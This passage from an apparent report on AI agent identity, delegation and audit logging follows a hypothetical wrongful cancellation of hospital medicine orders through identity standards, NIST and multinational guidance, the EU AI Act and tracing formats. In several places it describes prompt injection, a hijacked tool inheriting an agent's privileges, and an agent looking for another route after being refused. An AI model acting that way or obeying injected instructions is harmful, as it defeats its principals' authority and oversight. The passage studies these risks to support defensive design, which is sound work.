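There is also no agreement on what an agent identity should identify. In another Internet-Draft, Sharif defines it as a non-transferable credential for one specific instance of an agent. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the running program, and the authority delegated to it. If the supplier runs three copies of the purchasing agent, they share a model and a configuration but are three separate running programs. An investigator would want to know which copy cancelled the orders and whether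 someone had changed its instructions that morning. SPIRE can identify the copy, but may miss a change to its instructions if they are stored outside the software package it checks.

### Consent and withdrawal

The OpenID Foundation, an industry body that sets standards for signing in, has published two specifications that address the time between an employee's consent and an agent's action. With Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an agent that needs approval at night can send a request to the employer's identity provider, which asks the employee on their phone. The agent receives a token only if the employee agrees. Otsuka and colleagues object that people cannot approve requests as fast as agents make them, so CIBA suits occasional large decisions better than routine calls.

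Under the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol (CAEP), the identity provider immediately notifies every subscribed server when authority is withdrawn, so the server need not wait for a token to expire. In the medicine case, the supplier and the Singapore operator would have to set up this subscription in advance.

The OpenID Foundation has a community group on AI identity management, which published a white paper in October 2025. The foundation's March 2026 reply to a NIST request for information describes a mismatch between the fine-grained answers that users and agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have put in place (OpenID Foundation, 2026). A subgroup catalogues the resulting security risks.

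| Mechanism | What it adds | Status | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Separate names for the person and the agent | Published IETF standard | Does not force permissions to narrow |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | A credential for a running program | In production use | Covers identity, not permissions |
| WIMSE proof tokens | Identity that survives intermediaries | Under development at the IETF | Unfinished |
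| AIMS | A combined design for agents | Individual Internet-Draft | Security analysis missing in April 2026 |
| Transaction Tokens | Details of the original authorization, passed along a chain of calls | Emerging specification | Unfinished |
| CIBA | Approval on a separate device | Published OpenID standard | Too slow for frequent requests |
| CAEP | Prompt notice that access has ended | Published OpenID standard | Servers must subscribe |

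### Longer chains and company boundaries

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that existing methods work well for a single delegation but badly for longer chains. They found no deployed protocol that could prove which person authorized which agent to take a particular action at the third or fourth step. Few companies could probably reconstruct such a chain from their own observations, since only 24.4% of those in the Gravitee survey reported full visibility of communication between agents.

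The difficulty grows when the steps belong to different companies. If the duplicate checker came from a Japanese firm, the Singapore server might have no reason to trust that firm's identity provider. The companies might also describe permissions differently. If "manage orders" covered cancellation at one company but not at another, software could not test whether *C* is a subset of *A*. And the server would have no independent way to check that the purchasing agent had engaged the checker.

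The purchasing agent would also need to identify the agent it was engaging. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets an agent's operator publish an "agent card", a file listing the agent's name, skills and sign-in requirements. The operator writes the card and can sign it to protect it from alteration, but no outside party checks the contents. Tool descriptions in MCP have the same weakness.

Recursive delegation is one of five gaps described in the review. A second is that a valid credential cannot show whether an agent is still pursuing its user's aim. For example, a manufacturer's web page might contain hidden instructions to cancel competing orders, a technique known as prompt injection, and the agent could follow them while passing every identity check. A third is that an operator can run hundreds of copies of an agent under one credential. The other two are poor oversight of agents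 already in use and the resources needed to perform all these checks for very large numbers of agents.

Otsuka and colleagues regard the gaps as structural and want researchers to design agent identity from first principles. NIST takes nearly the opposite position in its August post. It describes shared credentials, permanent keys and excessive permissions as old problems, and says the foundational standards for addressing them already exist but will have to evolve.

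The two positions are partly compatible because they address different situations. A company that controls its agents, servers and identity provider can already give every agent its own short-lived credential. The payments company Block has deployed SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production, according to the review. NIST's position is convincing for such companies, while the review's evidence is strongest for chains that cross company boundaries. The review's proposal that identity systems should also verify intent is harder to accept. Border authorities find passports useful even though a passport does not show what a traveller plans to do. Permission limits, monitoring and human approval may be better ways to deal with a hijacked agent.

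### What NIST has delivered

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. Its announcement, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, lists three pillars: support for industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies, support for open-source agent protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST promised research, guidelines and other results "in the months ahead" without giving dates.

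Its most specific work on identity began twelve days earlier at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, propose a project on applying existing identity standards to agents. This draft concept paper has five areas of interest:

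- telling agents apart from people
- controlling what agents may do
- linking an agent to the user who delegated authority to it
- linking logged actions to the agent that took them
- tracking where an agent's instructions and data came from

Booth and colleagues list MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE among the standards the project might use. On the hardest matters, they ask readers questions instead of making proposals. For example, they ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to handle work "on behalf of" someone else.

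The proposed project covers agents inside an organisation, such as those that manage calendars, analyse security data or deploy software. The first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources. The German supplier could therefore use the results to organise its own agents, but they would help the Singapore operator less because it receives requests from agents it does not control.

Public comments closed on 2 April. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for a November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The notice still describes the NCCoE project as planned.

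| NIST work | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Concept paper on agent identity | Draft published in February; comments closed |
| Blog posts on agent identity | Two published, in August and October |
| Guidelines on protecting tokens | Final version published in September; not specific to agents |
| NCCoE demonstration project | Planned |
| Practice guide with example systems | Announced as the project's eventual result |

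The August post draws on the public comments. Its main recommendation is that organisations treat agents as "first-class entities", each with its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. NIST also advises short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, each valid for only one service. It suggests a sandbox for agents on a user's own computer, as MCP's guidance does for local tool servers. NIST is less confident about consumer agents, because a shop has little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself, and methods for issuing agents credentials bound to a user's identity are at an early stage.

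NIST announced that the next post would set out principles for durable agent design, and it appeared on 27 October as *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The tenets indicate NIST's thinking to designers earlier than the practice guide can, but a blog post is neither a standard nor a tested example system.

NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens on 15 September. They are the most complete result so far, and they apply to an agent's tokens as to any others. NIST has also published joint guidance on AI incidents, which concerns preparation and response more than identity.

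According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledged in August that US federal agencies, too, had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

### Joint guidance from five countries

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) goes further than NIST in recommending specific controls. Six cyber security agencies wrote it: the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and two US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). Australia first published it on 1 May, and Canada issued its own edition in July. The document is non-binding general advice.

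The agencies want developers to give every agent its own cryptographic keys or certificate. An organisation should keep a registry of trusted agents, regularly compare it with the agents running, and deny access to any agent or key not in the registry. An agent should supply fresh proof of its identity before every privileged call, because a server that relies on an earlier check may act on permission that is no longer valid.

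The agencies want an agent to have only the access its task requires, through credentials that expire when the job ends. An agent should not be able to change its own privileges, and it should need specific approval to delegate unless the delegation has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. The agencies also want people, not the agent, to decide in advance which actions need human approval.

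They recommend monitoring an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs, and recording every change of identity or privilege. They advise operators to use several independent monitoring systems and to check agents' reports against system logs. Agents should not have write access to those logs.

One of their scenarios closely resembles the medicine case. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. Narrower permissions would have limited the attack, and a record of which tool prompted each action might have revealed it. A separate identity for the agent would not have exposed it.

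Some of the agencies' advice is hard to apply between companies. They recommend mutual TLS for every call between agents and services, a method that Carleton and Parecki judged impractical for MCP's open network. The agencies also expect mutual TLS to provide non-repudiation, meaning evidence that prevents a party from later denying what it did. TLS alone does not provide this, because both sides of a connection hold the keys that protect the messages, so a saved message does not prove to an outsider which side wrote it. A signed request provides that proof. The agencies also do not explain how one company's registry should recognise another company's agents.

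Their most restrictive recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A supplier that followed it would not let an agent cancel hospital medicine orders on its own. Many companies already use agents for riskier or more sensitive tasks, and may find the detailed controls more useful than the general limit.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore has two relevant guidance documents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched one of them, the Model Governance Framework for Agentic AI, in January 2026. Otsuka and colleagues describe it as a set of principles for deploying agents, including accountability and human oversight. An organisation can use it to decide who should answer for an agent, but would still need a technical method to identify that agent to others.

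In October 2025, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore issued an addendum on securing agentic AI that addresses the technical problem more directly. It lists identity spoofing as a threat and calls for a registry of trusted agents, verifiable credentials and short-lived tokens. It also recommends that agents not pass privileges to one another without explicit authorization. These recommendations largely match those of the six agencies, so a German company and a Singapore operator could adopt similar controls without a treaty between their governments, but they would still lack a common format for the delegation itself. A companion discussion paper describes agent identity and delegation as unresolved and calls for research on standard protocols.

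### The privacy objection

A persistent identifier makes an agent easier to hold to account and easier to track. If the purchasing agent presented the same identifier to every manufacturer, price service and carrier, those companies could combine their records and work out which medicines the supplier was short of. For a private person, the combined records might link their dealings with a clinic, a lawyer and a bank.

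One reply is to reveal less at each check by using a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an agent prove that it holds a valid credential without showing what the credential contains. Different servers cannot link these proofs to one another. Otsuka and colleagues accept that this hides the contents but object that each check still leaves a record of when it took place and who asked for it. They cite an analysis of company systems that found 144 machine identities for every human one, and argue that so many records would together reveal an organisation's activity in detail.

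Another possibility is to identify agents strongly only when the risk justifies it. An agent could look up a public price anonymously but would have to identify itself to cancel an order. Otsuka and colleagues recommend research on such tiers. Companies could also monitor agents in aggregate, which reduces the exposure of individuals but does not remove the conflict between investigation and privacy. Investigators have to connect events across agents and over time, and privacy depends on keeping those events separate. The review found no framework that achieves both.

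Short-lived identifiers offer a compromise. Booth and colleagues ask in the concept paper whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for a task. If the supplier issued a new identifier for each task, the Singapore server could recognize an authorized agent of the German supplier but could not use the identifier to link Monday's agent with Tuesday's. The supplier would keep the list linking each identifier to an agent and an employee. After a wrongful cancellation, the operator or an authority could ask the supplier to look up one entry without learning about the rest. This protects the employee's privacy in ordinary use, but the investigator depends on the supplier's records and its willingness to produce them.

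## What laws and standards require to be logged

The German supplier can tell the Singapore operator which agent cancelled the orders only if it kept a record. The AI Act requires automatic records for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, and most of the Act's detailed duties apply to this category. The supplier's ordering agent probably falls outside this category, even though hospitals depend on it.

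### Three articles of the AI Act

Article 12 concerns the design of the system. The European Union's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) requires high-risk systems to allow "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". An employee who writes a report after each job would not satisfy this. The log must capture events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone may have substantially modified it
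- helping the provider check how the system performs once customers are using it
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation

The article does not specify which events serve these purposes, what an entry should contain or how to protect the log from alteration. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, summarises them as the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers of all other high-risk systems must decide for themselves what to log, and an authority may later disagree with their choices.

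The European Union's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024) requires providers to keep a system's logs for a period appropriate to its purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers (aai-institute, *record keeping*). Other EU or national law, especially on personal data, can set a different period.

Article 19 covers only logs under the provider's control, but several companies hold parts of an agent's record. If the German supplier bought its agent and runs it on its own computers, the supplier has the logs and the agent's developer may have none. If the developer hosts the agent as an online service, the developer probably has them. The US model company and the Singapore server operator are neither provider nor deployer of the agent, so these articles do not require them to keep any records about it.

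Six months may also be too short for harm that appears slowly. If an agent that buys medicines for a hospital ordered an unsuitable substitute, doctors might take a year to connect patients' symptoms with it. A provider that had deleted its logs after six months would then have to show that this period was appropriate for such a system.

### When the duties begin

The logging duties should have applied from 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the law firm Osborne Clarke sets out line by line in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Union left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged but set new dates:

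- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts

These articles do not require any company to keep logs until December 2027. The regulation's preamble cites delays in standards, guidance and the appointment of national authorities as reasons.

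A high-risk system that enters the market or service before the relevant date stays exempt from these duties unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model, as long as at least one unit was on the market or in service before that date. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030.

How many agents benefit will depend on what counts as a significant change. A developer that replaces an agent's language model every few months may well be changing its design each time, whereas one that only edits the agent's instructions could argue that the design is the same. An agent's behaviour can also change during use, for example because it accumulates memories of earlier tasks. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.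 A useful log would therefore have to record changes to the agent as well as its actions.

Under the amendments, most of the AI Act will no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements, including those on keeping logs, to the machinery rules by August 2028. For medical devices and other products that remain under the Act, the Commission can limit specific duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, where product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until August 2027 to decide, so manufacturers of AI-based medical devices cannot yet be sure which law will set their logging requirements.

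### Whether the ordering agent is high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under Annex III or Annex I. Nannini and colleagues apply the Annex III list to nine common kinds of agent. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk. An agent that modifies customers' orders or processes invoices normally isn't, unless it also contributes to decisions such as who receives credit. Annex III covers some health care decisions, such as triaging emergency patients, but not buying medicines.

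An argument under Annex I is more plausible. Under the amended Act, a component qualifies as a safety component if its malfunction endangers people's health and safety. A new paragraph excludes AI used solely for purposes such as automation or efficiency, but the next paragraph includes it again if its failure would endanger health and safety. The case of the hospital that had to delay treatment seems to fit this description exactly.

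However, a safety component counts under Annex I only if the product it belongs to falls under one of the listed laws and requires a safety assessment by an outside body. The ordering agent is not part of a medical device or a lift, and the laws in Annex I do not cover medicines. The agent is therefore almost certainly not high-risk, and these three articles do not require the supplier to log the agent's actions.

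This could change if the supplier began to use the agent to rate its purchasing staff, for instance by how often they approved bad orders. That use would fall under the employment category of Annex III. Under Article 25, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, the provider's duties pass to any company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or that changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The supplier could therefore become a provider even if it wrote none of the software.

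For a high-risk agent, the amended Article 25 also covers tool servers. The agent's provider and any company that supplies tools or services for it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Tools that their makers offer to the public under an open-source licence are exempt. The amendments also allow authorities to impose fines for breaches of this duty. The provision does not mention logs, but a provider could use it to ask the Singapore operator for records of what happened after each call. If the agent is not classified as high-risk, its provider has to negotiate for those records as an ordinary customer.

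### What the two draft standards would add

Two standards are meant to supply the detail missing from Article 12. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, provides the technical foundation, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the requirements of the AI Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). Only the European standard would need to be cited for companies' logging to be presumed compliant with Article 12.

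The draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes a typical log entry as a combination of five elements:

- the time of the event
- the component, system or user that produced the entry
- a code for the type of event
- the content, such as an input or output
- a label for its severity

The log entry for one cancellation might give the time as 21:04:07, the source as the second copy of the purchasing agent, the event as a cancellation request, the content as the order number, and the severity as high.

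In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Much of the draft's description of logs uses "can". For example, logs can include inputs, outputs, error messages and decisions such as approving a transaction. The requirements are more general. A system's logging functions shall be able to record events that help identify risks, and shall let a reader connect related events where technically feasible and necessary to manage risk. The organisation shall identify what it needs to do to protect the log's integrity and confidentiality. Its documentation shall justify its choice of events and, where applicable, explain what the system does if the log's memory fills.

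The draft bases the choice of events on risk. It groups the triggers for logging under three headings:

- **Operation:** software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests and their outcomes
- **Automated monitoring:** detected attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's intended field and gradual changes in the model's performance
- **Human oversight:** interventions by users or operators

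VDE's summary of the required information concentrates on failures, including error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. It also lists times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. In the medicine case, most of the error fields would stay empty because the server confirmed every cancellation and the agent reported success. Logging triggered by user requests and outcomes would record the instruction to clear duplicates and the final message that the job was complete. The log would include the cancellations in between only if the provider had identified wrongful cancellations as a risk.

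According to VDE, the draft recommends long-term storage only for logs that a company needs for legal or regulatory purposes. The company has to set rules on who can read, write and delete entries. It may give an outside party access only if that party has the necessary permissions and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. A supplier could use these conditions to share logs safely or to justify refusing to share them.

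The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), now covers only logging, a narrower scope than that of the January version Nannini and colleagues used. It requires the provider to identify hazardous situations and choose a level of traceability to match them. If the possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Delayed treatment can cause irreversible harm, so the provider of a high-risk ordering agent might need to keep logs for well over six months.

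CEN defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. This is useful for agents because the most important fact may be that nobody approved an action. The draft's examples, such as temperature readings, alarm signals, processor use and changes in data quality, suit industrial equipment better than office software. A reply from a tool server could count as an input from a connected system, but providers have to infer this themselves.

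The contents list of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes separate clauses on events that indicate hazardous situations, events that suggest a substantial modification, and events that help providers and deployers monitor the system. Other clauses cover log storage, log protection, and the continual reassessment of which events to log.

### How far the standards have got

According to Smith, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage and prEN 18229-1 had reached public enquiry by 5 June 2026. The international committee did not skip the final draft, so it may have changed some of the 2025 wording. The Serbian standards institute, ISS (2026), gives 27 July as the date of the European draft's next step.

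Neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor CEN's logging standard is a finished European standard yet. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the German edition of ISO/IEC 24970 as a project based on the final draft. The catalogue entry for CEN's logging standard gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, well after the committee's target of late 2026. If CEN keeps to that date, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months to apply the standard before their duties begin, and less if the Commission takes time to cite it in the Official Journal.

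### Which entries the German supplier would need

The supplier could still use the two drafts voluntarily, or its hospital customers could require it to in their contracts. If the supplier treated the purchasing agent as high-risk, the drafts would apply roughly as follows.

| Event in the medicine case | Relevant part of the drafts | Would the log contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| The employee asks the agent to clear duplicates | ISO/IEC trigger for user requests | Yes |
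| The model proposes to cancel an order | ISO/IEC text on outputs and decisions | If the provider identified wrongful cancellation as a risk |
| The employee approves, or nobody does | ISO/IEC trigger for human oversight; CEN's definition of an event | An approval, yes; a missing approval, only if the system expected one |
| The duplicate checker returns its list | ISO/IEC text on exchanges between AI systems | If the provider chose to record it |
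| The checker receives permission to read orders | No specific heading in either contents list | If the provider chose to record it |
| The Singapore server confirms the cancellation | ISO/IEC text on external data; CEN's text on connected systems | Probably |
| The developer installs a new language model | CEN clause on substantial modifications | If the change might be substantial |

To find out what went wrong, an investigator would most need the order list the model read, the duplicate checker's output and the exact cancellation requests. The log would contain these only if somebody had foreseen the problem. An investigator who had only the employee's instruction and the final success message could establish that the agent had received a reasonable task and reported it complete, but not whether the model, the checker or the server had caused the error.

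There are good reasons to let providers choose what to log. The ISO/IEC draft notes that logging costs money and can slow a system down, and that developers often discover what they need to record only after deployment. A fixed list for all AI systems would make a spam filter record entries designed for an industrial robot. It might also become outdated, since a list written in 2022 would probably have omitted calls to tool servers.

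Two providers can both follow the ISO/IEC draft standard and still produce logs that are hard to compare. The draft includes a model data structure, but only as an example in an informative annex. For agents, a short list of compulsory fields seems worth the added burden. The agent software already handles the tool's name, the input values and the server's reply as structured text, so it could save them with little extra work. Recording who had delegated authority to whom would take more effort, because many companies still let agents use employees' credentials.

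### Comparable texts outside the EU

China has had a general six-month rule for keeping logs for much longer than the EU. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to monitor and record the status of their networks and any security incidents, and to keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The law covers a wide range of companies, probably including those that offer an agent as an online service in China. But a network log might show only that the agent connected to a tool server, not what it did there, such as which order it cancelled.

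China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, addresses AI more directly, as does advice on open-source agents from CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team. Both are guidance, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from them.

The United States has no federal law comparable to Article 12. Its most specific advice is the non-binding guidance on agents that CISA and the NSA wrote with four foreign agencies. Singapore's framework for agentic AI is also voluntary.

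| Text | Events | Retention | Protection from alteration | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Events relevant to risk, modification and monitoring | At least six months | Not mentioned in these articles | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| ISO/IEC 24970, 2025 draft | Chosen by risk, with a list of triggers | Set by the organisation | The organisation must identify its integrity requirements | Voluntary |
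| prEN 18229-1, May 2026 draft | Chosen by risk, with groups of events | For irreversible harm, until someone can identify and attribute it | Separate clause on log protection | Voluntary; can give a presumption of compliance once cited |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network status and security incidents | At least six months | General duty to protect network data | Binding on network operators |

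The EU and China both set a six-month minimum for keeping logs, but their logging requirements differ in other ways. A company operating in both places could set one minimum retention period but might have to keep different records for each law.

### Whether regulators are converging

Similar ideas appear in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published in July after a conference in Singapore. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. A companion report proposes ten principles for managing the risks of agents, among them traceable identity and auditability, and compares each with governance texts from the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. This comparison does not by itself show that regulators are converging on automatic,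 tamper-evident logs from which an investigator can reconstruct an agent's decisions.

The evidence for an international baseline is strongest for automatic recording. The AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and both draft standards build on it. China's law requires technical measures to record network events, but does not require AI systems to log their own decisions.

Laws and standards agree less on tamper evidence, which lets a reader detect whether someone has altered the log. Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) do not require it. The ISO/IEC draft says logging "can" include a check for tampering, but requires the organisation only to identify its own needs for integrity protection. The six agencies' advice to deny agents write access would stop the purchasing agent from deleting records of its mistakes, but would not reveal a change by an administrator. To detect that, the supplier would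 need a further safeguard, such as a hash chain that links each entry to the one before.

In CEN's draft, traceability under Article 12 means that an authority or provider can reconstruct enough of how the system functioned to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The purchasing agent could pass both checks, because it may have been the right version and clearing duplicate orders was its purpose. An investigator could confirm this from the log and still not know why the agent treated those particular orders as duplicates. To find out, the investigator would need the information the model received and the calls it proposed, and might still have to infer the reason.

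The documents differ most on features specific to agents. Neither European contents list has a heading on tool calls, sub-agents or delegated authority. The ISO/IEC draft comes closest by mentioning "decision handoffs" between interacting AI systems as a possible source of log data. The six agencies are more specific about delegation and recommend recording the chain of grants. NIST's concept paper on agent identity raises the link between an agent's actions and the person who authorized them, mainly as a topic for further work.

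The EU's amendments mention "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes defining which technologies an outside assessment body is qualified to examine, and this creates no logging duty. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents or their use of tools. They also cite a report in which The Future Society, a policy organisation, expected that the forthcoming standards would not adequately address the risks of agents.

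Bengio and colleagues describe the practices behind their ten principles as uneven in maturity, and multi-agent systems and their supply chains as still a subject of research, so it would be premature for regulators to prescribe every detail of a log that spans five agents and three companies. A record of each tool call and its result is much simpler, and the Commission could recommend one soon. The amended Act requires it to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26, which include the logging duties for high-risk systems. Even a precise recommendation would leave the German supplier's ordering agent outside the rules, because Annexes I and III determine its classification.

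## Making a log reliable across several organisations

An investigator looking into the hospital's missing medicines has to establish what the agent did, on whose authority it acted and whether the records are genuine. Laws and draft standards let each company decide most of what its log contains. The German supplier, the US model company and the Singapore operator would therefore have to agree on what to record and how to match their entries. Each would also need a way to show that nobody has changed its entries since they were recorded.

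### What to record for each tool call

An entry for one tool call can be short. In this sample, the purchasing agent cancels one of the orders.

| Field | Sample entry | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 November 2026, 21:04:07 UTC | When the call took place |
| Trace and call identifiers | 7c1e5b90…, 51b7e0c9… | Which entries at other companies belong to the same task |
| Agent and version | purchasing-agent 3.4, copy 2, with the name of its language model | Which program made the call |
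| Principal | Employee 0417 of the German supplier | For whom the agent acted |
| Token identifier | Serial number 66f0 | Which grant of access the agent used |
| Server and tool | Singapore ordering server, cancel_order, hash of the tool's definition | What the agent called, and how the operator described it that day |
| Arguments | Order 88213 | What exactly the agent asked for |
| Result | Confirmed | What the server replied |
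| Approval | None requested; the supplier's rule 12 allows this | Whether a person agreed |

The log should hold a token's serial number instead of the token itself, because anyone who read the complete token could use it until it expired. A company that wants to keep order numbers secret can combine each one with a long random value, record a hash of the result, and store the random value elsewhere. Without the random value, an outsider could discover a five-digit order number by hashing all 100,000 possibilities and seeing which one matches.

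The software that enforces the supplier's rules should fill in the approval field, because a model's own account of why it was allowed to act may be wrong. In *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, Goli (2026), an engineer at the bank Capital One, recommends recording the decision, the version of the rules, the information behind the decision and any human approval. Goli also wants the record to show when an agent is refused and looks for another route, which a log of only successful calls would miss.

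These fields show what the agent did, but often not why. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) draws on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what a report on an agent security incident should contain. It recommends that companies keep as much as possible of the agent's context, which is all the text the model could read when it acted. An attacker's instruction may appear there briefly and leave no other trace. The paper also recommends keeping the model's written reasoning, every change to the agent's memory, and the source or version of any outside data.

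The experts also propose that a report list both the tools an agent had permission to use and the tools it used, since an agent may have access to twenty and use only three. The report would also state whether the agent's design required approval and whether approval was switched off when it ran. For each tool call, the experts would record whether the agent used an employee's identity or its own.

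Logging needs extra care when agents work through web pages instead of tool servers. An entry such as "clicked at position 412, 655" is accurate but nearly useless unless the software also records that the button there cancelled an order.

The list of records that Pustozerova and colleagues propose is best read as an informed guess about what will matter, because they did not test whether an investigator could reconstruct an incident from those records. They also leave open which items should be compulsory.

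### Matching entries from three companies

For a trace to span three companies, every message about the task has to carry its identifier. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the main standards body for the web, defines one for this purpose. In the medicine case it would look like this:

00-7c1e5b90d2f84a3696be04f1a8d3c527-51b7e0c94d2a6f83-01

The first two digits give the version of the format. The next 32 are the trace ID, a random number for the whole task. The following 16 are the parent ID, which identifies one request within the task. In the last pair, 01 means that the sender may have recorded the request. The identifier would travel as follows:

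1. When the employee asks for duplicates to be cleared, the supplier's agent software generates the trace ID.
2. The agent software sends it to the US model company with each request to the model. If the model company supports tracing, it files its own entry under the same trace ID.
3. The agent software sends the tool call to Singapore with the same trace ID and a new parent ID.
4. The Singapore server records both, then contacts the manufacturer with the same trace ID and another new parent ID.

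The parent IDs also help when clocks are out of sync, a problem that Pustozerova and colleagues list among the difficulties of investigating systems spread over many machines. If the Singapore server's clock is three seconds slow, its log seems to show that a cancellation arrived before the agent sent it. Investigators can still use the parent IDs to tell which request led to which.

Only the trace ID passes between the companies. Each company stores its own log entries, so the investigator still has to ask all three for the entries with that ID.

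Some entries may be missing because busy companies often record only a sample of requests to save money. If each of the three independently kept one request in 100, all three would record the same request only once in a million. The last two digits of the identifier let the first company's choice guide the others, but W3C treats them as a recommendation because the caller may be malicious, faulty or much less busy than the receiver. Companies that want an audit record should therefore record every consequential tool call, even if they sample other requests.

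A company may also start a new trace at its boundary so that outsiders cannot connect its requests. W3C permits this for privacy but wants companies to do it rarely. If the Singapore operator did so, it could preserve the link by recording the old and new trace IDs together.

A trace ID does not authenticate anyone. An attacker can copy one and attach it to unrelated requests, which would then appear in the supplier's trace. W3C forbids personal information in these fields, so the employee's name must reach the server another way, such as in a delegation token.

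Matching entries are easier to compare if the companies use the same field names. Many companies use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides software and common names for traces and other monitoring data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has, for example, separate field names for the model a company requested and the model that answered, which matters when a provider silently directs requests to a newer version. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists further names for the Model Context Protocol's methods, versions and resources.

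The agent conventions were still marked "Development" in an April 2026 edition, so field names could change. The conventions also omit by default much of what Pustozerova and colleagues want to keep. A company has to opt in to record the model's instructions, the messages it received and produced, and the tool definitions. With the default settings, a trace of the medicine case could show which model answered and when, but omit the order list that it misread.

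### Whether MCP lacks a tracing and logging standard

The software engineer Kapil Duraphe criticizes MCP in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, which the International Association of Privacy Professionals published on 30 September 2026. Duraphe praises the protocol's new central access controls but objects that it lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. Duraphe believes companies assume, until an incident forces them to look, that they could find out what an agent did and who authorized it.

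The July 2026 specification supports the objection on logging more than on tracing.

| What an investigator needs | What the specification provides |
|---|---|
| A shared trace identifier | A reserved field with a fixed format; sending it is optional |
| The agent software's name and version | A field that software SHOULD fill in; nobody verifies it |
| A record of calls at the agent software | A recommendation to log tool usage "for audit purposes", without a list of fields |
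| A record of calls at the tool server | No matching item in the security rules for tools |
| Protection from alteration | No rule in the parts on tools, tracing or logging |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Overview* (2026) reserves the names for trace identifiers and requires the W3C format whenever they are present. Several software kits already sent these identifiers. According to MCP developers, the proposal behind the change was meant to stop others from choosing different names for the same field, which would break traces between companies. MCP therefore has a tracing standard, but a server can ignore the field and still conform to it.

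The protocol also has a logging feature, described in Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026), that lets a server send messages to agent software while handling a request, such as a warning that a database connection failed. The feature was never an audit log. The server may send messages only if the agent software asks for them, their content is free-form, and they must not include information that identifies a person. The July revision deprecates the feature and directs developers to ordinary program output or OpenTelemetry. According to the documentation for Model Context Protocol's Python software kit, nothing in the protocol replaces it.

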